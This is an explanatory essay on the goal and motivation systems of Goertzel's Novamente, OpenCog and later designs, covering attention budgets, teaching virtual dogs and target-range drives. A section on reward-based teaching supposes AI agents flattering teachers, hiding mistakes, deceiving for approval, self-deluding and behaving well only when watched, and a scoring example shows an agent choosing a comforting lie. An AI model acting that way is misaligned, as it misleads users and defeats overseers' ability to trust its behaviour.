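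- If the goal needs both subgoals, they share one amount. In Goertzel's example, a game of fetch has $10, and the dog has to get the ball and deliver it. Those two subgoals can claim at most $10 between them, so neither can claim anything without checking with the other.

Promises can pass down through several levels. In the 2014 book's example, a robot that needs to keep up its energy could get a battery or find an electrical outlet. To find an outlet, it could remember where it last saw one or ask somebody, and to ask somebody it must first find a person. Every promise comes originally from a top-level goal. The total an Atom holds in promises therefore shows how much it is currently needed for the goals, whereas its STI shows how much attention it gets for any reason.

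Giving a goal STI also changes what the system thinks about. The CogPrime overview describes an imaginary robot whose teacher asks it to use blocks to build something she hasn't seen before. The goal of pleasing the teacher receives a lot of STI, because there is now a fairly clear way to achieve it, and the goal of gaining knowledge receives less. The Atom for block building enters the attentional focus, so many later inferences are about blocks. The robot has learned that new concepts often surprise people, so the processes that invent concepts also get more STI. One of them blends "car" with "man", and the robot builds a car-man.

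Knowledge presumably matters to the robot as much as it did before the teacher spoke, but the robot can do less to pursue it at the moment. The balances therefore combine how much a goal matters with how easily the system can pursue it right now.

### From promises to an action

To choose an action, the system needs an estimate of how feasible each goal is. Every goal has a set of feasibility entries, each giving a chance of success, the degree to which the goal would be achieved, and the effort required. The system can sometimes estimate these before it has a plan. If most goals of a certain kind have been easy, a new one probably will be too.

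A MindAgent then selects goals by combining their promises with their feasibility. For each selected goal, it looks for a procedure that balances the chance of success against the effort. Goertzel describes the problem as maximizing the odds of "getting a lot of goal-important stuff done" with the resources available. He expected the problem to become quite subtle, but thought simple heuristics would be enough at first. A procedure already selected for one goal may also achieve another, so it can be used for both with little or no extra effort.

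This is an explicit optimization that compares different goals on one scale, and it is the closest thing in the goal economy to a utility calculation. But the weights are amounts of promised attention, which the system can change from one moment to the next.

The selected procedures go into a pool, and a separate component decides which of them can run together. A robot might stack blocks while glancing at Bob for approval, provided it doesn't have to watch the blocks constantly. Running a procedure requires actual STI, so each part of the procedure converts some of the promise into STI, gives that STI to the system in exchange for processing, and passes the remaining promise to the next part. Anything left at the end goes back to the goal. If an important goal has no workable procedure, another MindAgent directs learning toward finding one.

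The hardest part of the choice is predicting how the world will react. Goertzel and colleagues discuss a proposal by Min Jiang to treat action selection as a game between the agent and the world. The agent would predict the world's response to its action, work out its best reply, predict the response to that, and so on, looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. The world can respond in far too many ways for a robot to find an equilibrium in real time, unless the robot reduces those responses to a few important features. For the dog, these might be whether the owner looks down, scolds it or drops some food.

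It's also unclear why an equilibrium is the right target. The world as a whole has no payoff, so a good forecast of its reactions would be enough. The book's more practical point is that the agent needs a world model it can consult quickly, since detailed inference will usually be too slow.

### One hungry dog with a budget of 100

This example follows a dog through one full cycle. The numbers are illustrative, and so is the scoring formula, because the designers did not specify the exact formula.

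The dog has two top-level goals, being fed and pleasing its owner, and the bank has 100 units to divide between them. It's dinnertime, so being fed gets 70 and pleasing the owner gets 30. PLN finds two ways for the dog to be fed, chicken from the table and kibble from the bowl. Either would be enough, so each gets a promise of 70. The dog can please its owner by fetching the ball, and the subgoals of getting and delivering the ball share a promise of 30. The promises total 170 units, although the goals have only 100.

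The simplest score that uses all the quantities in the design is:

score = promise × chance of success × degree of success − cost

Chicken completely satisfies the goal of being fed, so its degree is 1. Kibble's degree is 0.4, to match the earlier example, where chicken had a utility of 10 and kibble 4. The dog has a 0.9 chance of getting the ball and a 0.8 chance of delivering the ball once it has it, so its chance of completing the whole game is 0.72.

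| Option | Promise | Chance | Degree | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bark at the table | 70 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 25 |
| Walk to the bowl | 70 | 1 | 0.4 | 10 | 18 |
| Fetch the ball | 30 | 0.72 | 1 | 16 | 5.6 |

Barking wins. The dog can't bark with a ball in its mouth, so fetching has to wait.

The barking procedure receives the full promise of 70. Its first part, walking to the table, claims 4 units and pays them to the bank. The bark claims another 6. The goal cancels the promise for kibble after the first claim. The unused 60 units of promise for chicken go back to the chicken subgoal. Being fed now has 60 units of real money left, pleasing the owner still has 30, and the bank has the other 10.

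Suppose the owner looks down and drops some chicken, so the Atom "the dog is fed" becomes truer. In the overview, the Atoms for a good result pass some of their STI to the actions and processes that led to it. If the Atom for the dropped chicken has 20 units, it might pass 5 to barking and 5 to the owner's looking down. The success also raises the schematic's probability. If the earlier 0.5 had the weight of ten observations, it becomes 6 out of 11, or about 0.55. The Atoms will lose the extra STI to rent over the next few cycles, but the schematic will still have its new probability at dinner tomorrow.

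If the owner ignores the dog, the estimate falls to 5 out of 11, or about 0.45. Suppose the bank tops the goal back up to 70 each time. Barking still scores higher after two failures in a row, but after three the dog goes to the bowl. It switches once the chance of getting chicken drops below 0.4, as the expected utility maximizer did in the earlier example. The match depends on the two options costing the same and the degrees being chosen to match the utilities.

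The choice between goals works differently. After dinner, the bank might give 20 units to being fed and 80 to pleasing the owner. Barking now scores 0, walking to the bowl scores −2, and fetching the ball scores 41.6. A utility function can easily represent this change, because food is worth less to a full dog. As with the dog that played on Monday and ate on Tuesday, it would have more trouble if the split changed only because the dog had just passed a ball and importance had spread from the ball to the goal of pleasing the owner.

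### How a subgoal can take over

The 2014 book warns that a system's attention can drift away from the goals its programmers set, even if it can't edit those goals. A system with several top-level goals may find some much easier than others and stop pursuing the hard ones. The neglected goals remain in memory but no longer affect what the system does.

A subgoal can also be promised more units than any one of the goals it serves has. Suppose the dog has three top-level goals with 40, 30 and 30 units, and staying near the owner helps with all of them. That subgoal could collect promises of up to 100 units, more than twice the balance of the largest top-level goal. This may be sensible as long as the owner does help with all three.

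The more serious problem is a subgoal that no longer serves its purpose. The dog might learn to wait by a cupboard where its owner keeps treats, and the owner might later move them. If the system no longer has a record of why it adopted the subgoal, and doesn't detect that the reason has gone, it may keep rewarding the dog for waiting by an empty cupboard. Goertzel and colleagues thought the right parameter settings could prevent this by making the system give enough attention to checking whether its subgoal links were still correct. But that checking would have to compete with everything else for the system's limited attention.

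### Activity that no goal directs

The design expected some activity to be spontaneous rather than goal-directed, and the two kinds were supposed to help each other. Goertzel's example in the overview is unstructured play with blocks. An agent that has played with blocks a lot will be better at building something surprising when somebody asks. The request may also lead it to discover new patterns, which it can then use in later play.

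In the software, much of the spontaneous activity would come from background processes. Some scan the whole AtomSpace to update importance values or look for repeated patterns. Others combine existing concepts to see whether anything useful results, and the system discards much of what they produce. These processes can run without a promise from a goal, although a goal can send more money to one that looks useful, as in the car-man example.

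The designers described the intended split between goal-directed and undirected activity in words, without giving figures. The overview's first key claim is that general intelligence is possible in a system that "uses much of its resources seeking to achieve its goals". Goertzel and colleagues say that goals should explicitly control some of the system's activity, and in some cases a substantial part, while much of the rest is undirected. A system could fit that description whether it spent 30% or 70% of its effort on goals.

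The boundary between goal-directed and other activity is also blurry. Learning new things is a top-level goal in the robot preschool, so that goal could secure processor time for an afternoon of playing with blocks. The same play would then count as goal-directed. One workable test is whether an activity got its processor time through a promise from a top-level goal. A running system could log this and report the share of processor time allocated that way, which would be far more informative than "much".

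Even with a low share, the system could still be a utility maximizer. A maximizer that knew little about blocks might also play with them, because what it learned could be useful later. Play that continued long after it had stopped being useful for anything would be stronger evidence that the system wasn't a maximizer.

### What ran and what stayed on paper

When Goertzel wrote the Novamente paper, PLN, MOSES and the framework for executing procedures were all working. In different cases, they let a simulated humanoid play fetch, play tag or pass a simple version of a test for infants, in which a child has to find an object after seeing someone move it to a new hiding place. The economic system for attention and action selection was only an incomplete prototype. Goertzel considered the attention economy the most critical addition for getting the system beyond the level of an infant. The early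 games of fetch are therefore evidence for the learning methods but provide very little evidence about the goal economy.

By October 2012, the OpenCog team had tried using PLN and ECAN together to handle goals, but only in fairly simple cases in a virtual world. Goertzel thought the combination would, in principle, avoid both the usual trouble neural networks had with abstraction and the usual slowness of logical systems in responding in real time. The overview gives no results to show whether it did, and the car-man story is a thought experiment about a completed system.

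The 2014 book's chapter on choosing goals and actions also describes a design and contains no experiments. It doesn't test whether promises lead to better actions than a simple ranked list of goals would, or how often a subgoal remains active after it has stopped being useful. Jiang's game-theoretic method remained a proposal, as did letting a mature system change its own top-level goals. According to the book, there was essentially no science yet for that step.

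Goertzel explained the lack of tests by arguing that a design like CogPrime is hard to test meaningfully until nearly all of it is built and working together, because the parts are supposed to depend on one another. That may well be true, but it also means that the successes of PLN or MOSES on their own are only weak evidence for the goal system.

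## How were goals taught through reinforcement?

Programmers can give an AI system the goal of keeping some memory free, because a computer can measure its own free memory. But a new system has no concept of happiness, so the goal of making people happy is harder to program. Goertzel's designs therefore relied on human teachers as well as programmers. The teachers would demonstrate, reward and correct, as parents do, and the system would learn the harder goals from experience. Novamente tried this kind of teaching on its virtual dogs, which learned new tricks for praise. But the dogs had the goal of getting praise from the start, so the trials are better evidence about learning actions than about learning goals.

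### A pleasure signal that teachers could raise

Goertzel (2002) described an early version of the plan, in which Novamente had a PleasureNode, loosely equivalent to the signals that produce pleasure in a brain. The system's simplest goal was to increase the node's satisfaction. This was closer to a utility function than the later goal economy was, because the system tried to raise one number over time.

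Goertzel divided the values that should affect the node into "Easy" and "Hard". The Easy values included creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of patterns and preserving old ones that had been useful. Programmers could wire these in because the system could measure them mathematically. They could also wire in the system's own health as a value. Early prototypes had to treat running out of memory as bad immediately, without first working out that it would eventually be bad for other beings.

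The Hard values included life and the happiness of others. Programmers could wait until the system had formed its own concept of human happiness and then connect that concept to the PleasureNode. Goertzel doubted that this would work, because the concept would be spread over many nodes and links. It would be hard to find, and connecting it might distort it. He preferred to give teachers a direct way to increase the system's pleasure. If they did so repeatedly when the people around it were happy, it should learn that happy people are valuable.

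The system would have to tell when people were happy, but Novamente didn't yet have suitable vision or hearing. Goertzel put off work on these for at least a couple of years. He warned that a system without such perception could become superhumanly intelligent and still not know whether a human was happy.

### How a virtual dog learned a trick

The dogs lived in Second Life, an online world in which people control characters called avatars. In *An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents*, Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues (2008) called their teaching method imitative-reinforcement-corrective learning. The method was meant to find a program that produced the behavior the teacher wanted.

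To teach fetch, the teacher might first have an avatar run to a ball, pick it up and bring it back. The dog's legs were a different size and shape, so it couldn't copy these movements exactly. Instead, it generated candidate programs and used the demonstrations to estimate how good each one was. It then tried a promising program in front of the teacher, whose praise or disapproval showed more directly how good the program was. The teacher could also correct the dog during the attempt, for example by sending it back for a ball it had dropped.

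The estimates mattered because a search may go through thousands of programs, and a human teacher is too slow to give feedback on each one. Comparing a program with the demonstrations takes only processor time, so the dog could use these comparisons to discard most candidates and then try out the few that remained.

Goertzel recommended hillclimbing over MOSES, the program-evolving method, for fairly simple programs like these. Hillclimbing starts with a simple program, tries small changes, keeps the best result and repeats until no small change helps. It can get stuck on a mediocre program, so the search is repeated from several starting points. In the second volume of their book, Goertzel and colleagues add filters that limit which objects and perceptions a program can use, build programs from whole sequences of actions, and penalize long programs.

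The penalty helps because demonstrations contain accidents. Suppose the avatar happened to spin around before picking up the ball. A four-step program without the spin matches the demonstration with a score of 0.90, and a six-step program with it scores 0.95. If each step costs 0.03 (all these numbers are invented), the totals are:

0.90 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.78

0.95 − 6 × 0.03 = 0.77

The dog tries the shorter program. If the teacher did want the spin, the dog gets no praise and keeps searching.

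By 2010, Goertzel had reported teaching the dogs to play fetch, dance a simple series of moves, and kick, dribble and fake a shot in soccer. *A pragmatic path toward endowing virtually-embodied AIs with human-level linguistic capability* (2008) also mentions simple communicative acts. People could therefore teach the dogs short programs without writing any code.

The programmers predefined the dogs' goals, which included food, novelty, safety, and rewards and love from owners, according to Digital Trends. Because the dogs remembered what they found while exploring, they could also learn lessons that nobody intended. For example, a dog that found food after wandering off during training might learn to do it again.

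Novamente planned to use the PetBrain software in an online children's game. *Goertzel CV May 2021* still lists the game as "to be launched" in April 2010.

### What a reward can change

The simplest effect of a reward is to change which procedure the system uses for an existing goal. In OpenCog's *Probabilistic Evolutionary Learning Overview*, a procedure scores well if running it tends to precede achieving the goal "shortly later". Learning to fetch for praise fits this pattern. The short delay suits tricks, but it would lower the score of a procedure like studying for a month to surprise Bob.

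Rewards can also lead the system to adopt new subgoals. If praise usually comes when the ball is at the owner's feet, PLN can make getting the ball there a subgoal of pleasing the owner. If the ball is too big for its mouth, a dog with this subgoal might push it with its nose instead of getting stuck, as it would if it had learned only the fetching program.

*Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2013) describes an exercise that could distinguish learning a subgoal from copying a procedure. In a game world inspired by Minecraft, an agent watches another character build steps to reach a high object. It should then work out that building steps may help it reach something elsewhere. Finally, the agent wants a high object but has no building materials, so it has to find another way up. Copying the procedure would not work here, so success would be good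 evidence that the agent had learned the subgoal of getting higher. This was still work in progress in late 2013.

Top-level goals were harder to change. The designers didn't let an immature CogPrime system edit them. In *Goals and Meta-Goals*, Goertzel (2010) argued that no system could revise them in a goal-directed way, because a goal that is revised to serve another goal isn't at the top. He thought top-level goals could change only through spontaneous activity.

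Training could still produce a new top-level goal by accident. Goertzel called it "subgoal alienation" when a subgoal persists after the system has abandoned the goal it served. He had known people who took well-paid, unrewarding jobs to save for something they wanted, gradually lost interest in it, and kept the jobs. Similarly, a dog that first brought its owner the ball for praise might end up bringing it as a goal in itself.

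Training could also change what a goal means. The Atom "the owner is pleased" depends on the dog's concept of being pleased, which the dog learns from experience. If "good dog" accompanies every reward, the concept may come to mean little more than hearing those words. A programmer checking the list of top-level goals would still see the same Atom.

### Explicit and implicit goals

The changed meaning of "pleased" makes the dog's explicit goals differ from its implicit goals, the ones an outside observer would infer from its behavior. Goertzel (2007) drew this distinction in a talk on Novamente and developed it in *Goals and Meta-Goals*, adding that a system can have implicit goals without any concept of a goal.

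Goertzel used his own time at Webmind as an example. He thought he was giving equal weight to making money and building advanced AI. Looking back, he estimated that his actions had served AI about 70% and money about 30%. Goertzel applied Occam's razor to rule out contrived goals. He considered an implicit goal worth attributing to a system only if it described the system's behavior simply and naturally.

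In their formal model of intelligence, Goertzel and colleagues measure an agent from the outside, as an observer would. Each goal assigns a value from 0 to 1 to the agent's history, and the agent's total reward at any moment is the sum of the values from all the goals it has received. But they thought this perspective was "not necessarily very natural" for designing an agent.

*Goals and Meta-Goals* calls a goal system "well-aligned" when its explicit goals fairly accurately reflect its implicit ones. AI safety researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that an AI's goals match what people want. A dog that cared only about hearing "good dog", and knew this about itself, would be well-aligned in Goertzel's sense.

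A system can close the gap between its explicit and implicit goals in two ways. Suppose the dog's explicit goal is to please its owner, but it keeps performing for praise even when the owner is plainly tired of it. The dog could change its behavior to fit the goal, or it could change the goal to "get praised". Goertzel's 2007 proposal to record implicit goals as explicit ones suggests the second option. The programmers could then see what training had produced, which would be useful, but the system would also have adopted a training mistake as an explicit goal.

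### An ethical education in stages

Goertzel wanted teachers to introduce ethical values in an order the system could understand. In the 2002 essay, programmers wire in very general values at the top, and teachers add more specific ones below them, such as being good to humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had instead proposed that being good to humans should be the top-level goal and that everything else, including the system's own survival, should be a subgoal of it. Goertzel thought such a specific value would be unnatural for a nonhuman mind and unlikely to last.

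The general values also have a serious drawback, which Goertzel partly acknowledged. If an AGI starts by valuing life, valuing human life becomes one derived rule among others. That rule would have roughly the status that valuing cows has for us, and people disagree about how much cows matter.

The timing came from developmental psychology. Goertzel adapted Jean Piaget's stages of childhood thinking and added a later stage of deep self-understanding. He wanted Novamente to master each stage before moving to the next. Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj applied the same approach to ethics in *Stages of Ethical Development in Artificial General Intelligence Systems*, a workshop paper at AGI-08. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014), in *The Engineering and Development of Ethics*, a chapter they wrote with Bugaj and Joel Pitt, returned to the scheme:

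| Stage of thinking | Stage of ethics | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Infantile to early concrete | Pre-ethical | Show some empathy, but erratically |
| Concrete | Conventional | Understand fairness and the Golden Rule, and compare its conduct with that of others |
| Formal | Mature | Make its principles consistent, and use reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar cases |
| Reflexive | Enlightened | Question its deepest beliefs, and accept that ethical choices are often uncertain |

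The scheme draws on the psychologists Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how children reason about justice, and Carol Gilligan, who emphasized care for others. In an OpenCog system, PLN would handle much of the reasoning about principles, and internal simulation would help the system imagine another person's situation. The designers thought ethical development depended on reasoning and simulation working together.

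Teaching would rely heavily on example. Bugaj and Goertzel argued in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* that nobody should expect an agent to follow a principle until it has experienced or observed many examples of it. They also worried that an AGI could learn hypocrisy from people who preach one thing and do another. In *Experiential Interactive Learning with Novamente* (2004), Goertzel borrowed a method from parrot trainers in which one person plays the teacher, another plays a good student, and the two sometimes swap roles. He also wanted most of the system's first tasks to involve helping others, so that it would learn to cooperate while learning to think.

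The comparison with a child is weaker than it looks. In the 2002 essay, Goertzel pointed out that humans are born with a great deal of brain circuitry for recognizing faces and emotions, which is partly why other people's happiness can matter to us so directly. Parents build on that circuitry when they tell a child to think about how her brother feels, but an AGI might lack it when given the same lesson. The work with virtual dogs doesn't show whether the lesson would still succeed, because fetch and soccer belong to the earliest stage at best.

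### Does the system share the teacher's values or want approval?

A child who stops hitting her brother may have started to care about him, or may have learned to hit him only when no adult is watching. Her parents praise her either way, because they can reward only what they see. Similarly, rewarding an AI system for good behavior can teach it to value the behavior, the teacher's approval, or whatever makes the teacher approve, including deception.

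Wanting only the teacher's approval is largely harmless when an agent is learning tricks, since a dog that fetches only for praise still fetches, but it is a problem when the agent is learning ethics. In a Singularity Institute paper, Muehlhauser and a coauthor argued that human values are complex and difficult to specify, so a teacher's approval will leave out much of what the teacher cares about. Hibbard (2014) discussed "self-delusion", in which an agent alters its own observations so that it appears to be succeeding. An agent that wanted only to see its teacher smile could do this by showing itself a picture of a smiling teacher.

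The robot preschool made the problem worse, because pleasing the teacher was one of the top-level goals. A robot could pursue this programmed goal by flattering its teacher or hiding a broken toy.

The designers had several partial answers. In the 2002 plan, teachers' rewards weren't the only source of values, and the system would have senses for detecting happiness directly. These would help it learn the right lesson if it paid attention to people's happiness. But the teacher's signal would predict pleasure even better, and nothing in the plan prevented the system from learning to pursue that signal. Bugaj and Goertzel proposed choosing teachers who behave well. This deals with bad examples, but a system that only seeks approval can still learn what good teachers like to see.

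Goertzel and colleagues came closest to a direct answer in the first volume of the book. They pointed out that someone who seeks true love or world peace defines the goal herself, and only she knows whether she has achieved it. An external reward signal doesn't describe this kind of motivation well. They considered treating such goals as indirect routes to some basic internal reward, much as Goertzel's PleasureNode had done, but declined to build that assumption into a general theory of intelligence. This later view better describes an agent that really shares its teacher's values, but it doesn't explain how rewards would produce such an agent.

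A system that starts being kind because kindness earns approval will value kindness for its own sake only if that subgoal outlives its original purpose. The designers mostly treated this process, subgoal alienation, as a fault because it creates top-level goals by accident. Ethical teaching would require it to happen reliably to kindness and not to flattery, but they had no method for controlling which of the two it affected.

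In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought no method was likely to guarantee that an advanced AGI would be friendly to humans. They hoped to improve the odds, partly through ethical instruction suited to each stage of the system's development. A teacher could test whether the instruction had worked by withholding rewards or leaving the room and watching what the system did. Even if the instruction had failed, the system might behave well because it expected the rewards to resume or suspected a hidden camera.

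In OpenCog, programmers could also check which goal led to an action, because every promise of payment started with a top-level goal. If the robot left another child's toy alone, they could trace the promise behind that choice to see whether it came from the goal of pleasing the teacher or from a separate goal of not harming others. They would still have to know what "harm" meant in the system.

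## What changed when goals became drives with target ranges?

OpenPsi, the motivation module that OpenCog's developers introduced around 2011, gave goals such as earning a teacher's approval a target range, so that the system could have enough. Without a range, a robot may never have a reason to stop seeking approval. OpenPsi also filled a gap in the goal economy, in which the bank funded the top-level goals but no rule set how much each one should get.

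### From a need to an urge

OpenPsi takes its name and main ideas from psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, and some technical details from MicroPsi, Joscha Bach's software version of that theory. In CogPrime, as Goertzel and colleagues describe it in their 2014 book, each need is an Atom with code that keeps recalculating how well the system is meeting that need. Their examples include alertness, novelty, social contact and reward from teachers. For a lifelike dog, programmers could add hunger and thirst.

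Each need has a top-level goal whose STI shows how urgent the need is. While the need is within its target range, the goal has zero STI, so it has none to allocate to subgoals or actions. If the need leaves its range, the STI rises. Dörner calls this pressure an urge. A satisfied goal keeps its LTI, so the system doesn't forget it.

For example, a robot whose playroom has new toys every morning spends nothing on looking for novelty. If the toys stop changing, the need for novelty goes out of range, the goal's STI rises, and the system starts paying for exploration. The same rule would explain why the hungry dog's bank gave 70 units to being fed before dinner. After dinner it would give that goal nothing, at least until the dog got hungry again. (The smell of chicken might still push some STI toward the goal through the ordinary spreading of importance, which would weaken the cutoff.)

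The design also measures pleasure by comparing how satisfied the top-level goals are with how satisfied the system expected them to be. A dog that expected kibble and got chicken is pleased. The book leaves open how to average several goals and suggests that different averages would give systems different "personalities". Suppose one of the dog's goals is 0.9 satisfied and another 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.5. Cubing both numbers, averaging them and taking the cube root gives about 0.71, so with this average the dog could feel fairly content while neglecting one of its needs.

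### How modulators change the way the system thinks

Modulators are settings that affect the whole system. CogPrime took four of them from Psi. Activation gives extra STI to procedures that involve physical action or finish quickly. Resolution level affects how much effort the system puts into perception. Certainty affects how readily it accepts doubtful conclusions, and the selection threshold affects how firmly it sticks with its current goals.

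The book gives a formula for certainty. When PLN looks for the best answer to a question, it can rank the candidates by:

strength^p × confidence^(2 − p)

The modulator sets p, which lies between 0 and 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dog wants to know who is likely to give it food. A visitor has nearly always done so but has only been to the house a few times, so that answer has a strength of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.2. The owner gives in less often, but the dog has plenty of evidence, so that answer has a strength of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.8. With p at 1, the visitor scores 0.18 and the owner 0.48, so the dog begs from the owner. With p at 1.8, the visitor scores 0.60 and the owner 0.38, so the dog still wants food but begs from the visitor.

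Modulators are supposed to change how the system pursues its goals without changing the goals themselves. This is only roughly true of the selection threshold, which gives more STI to whichever goals had the most in the previous cycle. The threshold doesn't change the list of goals, but it does change how much attention each one gets.

Goertzel and colleagues describe emotions partly as combinations of these settings. Anger would combine high arousal, low resolution, few background checks and a strong focus on one goal. It would also need a tendency to harm others, which programmers would have to add because Psi doesn't include one. The team planned to include joy, curiosity and fear, but saw no need for anger, jealousy or hatred. They warned that an AGI with humanlike motives and more power than humans could be very dangerous.

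### The game experiments were about emotion

In *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2012) simulated agents with this kind of motivation and found that emotions could emerge from the interaction between an agent and its environment. The follow-up, *OpenPsi* (Cai, Goertzel and colleagues, 2013), used the model to control a virtual robot in a Minecraft-inspired game world. The researchers tried three scenarios and judged that the robot's emotions "fit quite well" with the circumstances.

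In both studies, the team also looked for a pattern from Lewis's dynamic theory of emotions, in which an emotion goes through trigger, self-amplification and self-stabilization phases. For example, thunder might frighten a dog, the fear might make the dog notice every other noise and become more afraid, and the dog might then settle into hiding under the bed. The team found "hints" of these phases in the first study and described them as evidence in the second.

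The fit between emotions and scenarios is hard to interpret because it depends on what the researchers thought a robot ought to feel. It is also weak evidence that target ranges are a good way to run a goal system, since a robot could look frightened at all the right moments and still let its battery run down. It would be more useful to run the same robot with and without target ranges and record how much of the time each need was satisfied.

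### Barking at dinner and barking at the door

By 2018 the developers wanted to use OpenPsi to coordinate chat with robot movement, and some of them were unhappy with it. A user, CICS-Oleg (2018), reported in *Can't find psi-run-per-demand and psi-step-per-demand* that the examples didn't run, and Linas Vepstas replied with a list of deeper problems. He thought OpenPsi's general method for choosing actions should be separated from its model of human psychology, which he called "very naive". Another developer, amebel, thought there was nothing left to separate, and suggested replacing the word "demand" in the action-choosing code with "goal".

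Vepstas also said that OpenPsi had trouble chaining rules that share a variable. To fetch what its owner is pointing at, a dog has to find an object and then pick up that same object, but OpenPsi could not yet pass the object from one rule to the next. It also had difficulty handling several needs at once, which is awkward for a design based on needs because an agent usually has more than one. A robot can stand on one leg while rubbing its belly, but it may not be able to raise a hand while scratching its knee with that hand.

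According to OpenPsi's documentation, if several rules use the same action for different goals, performing that action should achieve all of those goals, whichever rule the system selected. In *OpenPsi assumption of context-free goal fulfilment seems incorrect* (June 2019), a developer objected that one action can affect goals very differently in different contexts.

Suppose the dog has one rule that barking at the table gets food, and another that barking at a stranger protects the house. Under OpenPsi's assumption, barking at the table should also protect the house. The cognitive schematic avoids this mistake because it includes the context along with the procedure and the goal. OpenPsi was meant to work with schematics, so its assumption lost information that was essential to the larger design.

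A reply to the complaint described choosing actions by how well they achieve prioritized goals as "a classic optimization problem". So at least one person who knew the code saw half of OpenPsi as an optimizer.

### Two overgoals for changing motives

MetaMo is a more abstract framework for motivation from 2025. Lian and Goertzel connected it to OpenPsi in a paper for that year's AGI conference. It represents the system's state as a pair, written G × M, where G covers the goals and M the modulators. Each update has an appraisal step, where the system works out what a new situation means for its motives, and a decision step, where it chooses what to do. MetaMo also has a stability condition, which is meant to stop small differences from growing into large ones.

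Two "overgoals" sit above the ordinary goals. Individuation favors keeping a coherent identity, respecting safety limits and avoiding disruptive change. Transcendence favors exploration, growth and openness to revision. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) had already recommended balancing nearly the same pair in AI systems that can rewrite themselves.

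Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, give the overgoals a definite job. After each cycle, the system moves only part of the way from its old motivational state toward the newly calculated one. The fraction is:

α = α₀ × (1 − individuation) + β₀ × transcendence

Suppose α₀ is 0.3 and β₀ is 0.2, and a conversation suggests raising the weight of some goal from 50 to 80. If individuation is at 0.8 and transcendence at 0.2, the fraction is 0.1 and the weight rises to 53. With the two values swapped, the fraction is 0.4 and the weight rises to 62. Individuation slows the change, but even maximum individuation wouldn't stop it unless transcendence were at zero.

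### The needs of a conversational agent

Because a chatbot has no body, Mikeda and Goertzel replaced bodily needs with ones that matter in a conversation: competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation, affinity, legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits), nurturing and aesthetic coherence. The agent should keep each need within an acceptable band rather than "maximize nurturing forever" like a "pathological caretaker".

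The strength of an urge depends on how far a need is from its target:

urge = importance × φ(target − current level)

Here φ is a curve that makes large gaps disproportionately urgent. (Mikeda and Goertzel call the quantity they subtract a deficit, but the formula makes sense only if it is the current level.) They don't specify the curve or give any numbers, so the following example uses an ordinary S-shaped one:

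φ(gap) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (gap − 0.3)))

One of their two example agents, CompanionAgent, guides people through meditation and reflection. Suppose a student arrives in distress, and the agent's needs look like this:

| Need | Target | Current level | Gap | Importance | Urge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurturing | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Competence | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Legitimacy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 0.09 |

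Nurturing has by far the strongest urge, although it has the lowest importance. If the agent comforts the student and nurturing rises to 0.7, its urge falls to 0.12. Competence then has the strongest urge, so the agent has more reason to teach.

The formula has a single target, though, rather than a band. If nurturing rose to 0.95, the gap would be negative and the urge close to zero, but nothing would push the agent to nurture less. To keep a need within a band, the formula would also have to create an urge when the level is too high.

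### Ten steps from a message to a reply

The design has the agent go through ten stages every time it responds. With the distressed student, they go roughly as follows:

1. The agent finds signs of distress in the message and recalls recent sessions.
2. It estimates its needs and calculates the urges.
3. It derives its modulators from them. Arousal and resolution are high, and so is exteroception, which is attention to the user as opposed to the agent's own internal state.
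4. It summarizes this state as a feeling, in this case concern.
5. It appraises the situation as one of distress, with an opening for emotional support.
6. It lists possible actions, such as empathizing, guiding the student's breathing or staying silent.
7. It scores the actions and chooses to empathize and then guide the breathing.
8. It carries out the action, and only now produces the actual words.
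9. It compares the result with what it expected. The student responds well, so the agent becomes more likely to do the same in similar situations.
10. It updates its motivational state by the fraction that the overgoals allow.

The modulators come before the appraisal, so an agent can interpret the same message differently depending on its state. The design now has six modulators: valence, arousal, dominance, resolution level, focus and exteroception.

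In the seventh stage, the agent combines a fast judgment with a slow one. The fast judgment responds to the most pressing need, and counts for more when urgency and arousal are high. The slow judgment scores each action on every goal, multiplies each score by the goal's weight, and adds up the results. An action's score on a goal is the geometric mean of its ratings on the considerations in favor, reduced by any objections. Ratings of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, while ratings of 0.9 and 0 give zero, so a high rating can't make up for a complete failure on another consideration under the same goal.

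Mikeda and Goertzel say that objections have "veto-like force", especially those about legitimacy or safety. But in their printed formula, an objection reduces only the score for the goal it belongs to. Suppose a comforting lie scores 0.8 for nurturing, 0.8 for affinity and 0 for legitimacy, while an honest reply scores 0.5 for all three. With equal weights, the lie totals 1.6 and the honest reply 1.5, so the agent would choose the lie. For a true veto, the agent would have to count the objection against every goal, or multiply the total by it.

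This scoring rule is also closer to a utility calculation than anything in the original goal economy. It adds up how well an action serves all the goals, and the slow judgment favors the action with the highest total.

### Is keeping a need within a band different from maximizing it?

The other example agent, ResearchAgent, helps with scientific work. When a user asks for a summary of the literature on sleep and memory, the request is so broad that uncertainty goes well outside its band. The agent asks a question to narrow the request. If the answer brings uncertainty back within the band, the agent starts searching. An agent that minimized uncertainty could always find another question to ask, and would stop only when some other goal outweighed that one.

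A band also changes how an agent trades needs against one another. Suppose CompanionAgent has two options with these results:

| Option | Nurturing (band 0.7 to 0.9) | Competence (band 0.6 to 0.8) | Sum of levels | Total distance outside the bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep comforting | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Teach a breathing exercise | 0.75 | 0.7 | 1.45 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the sum keeps comforting the student. An agent that tries to stay within the bands teaches the exercise.

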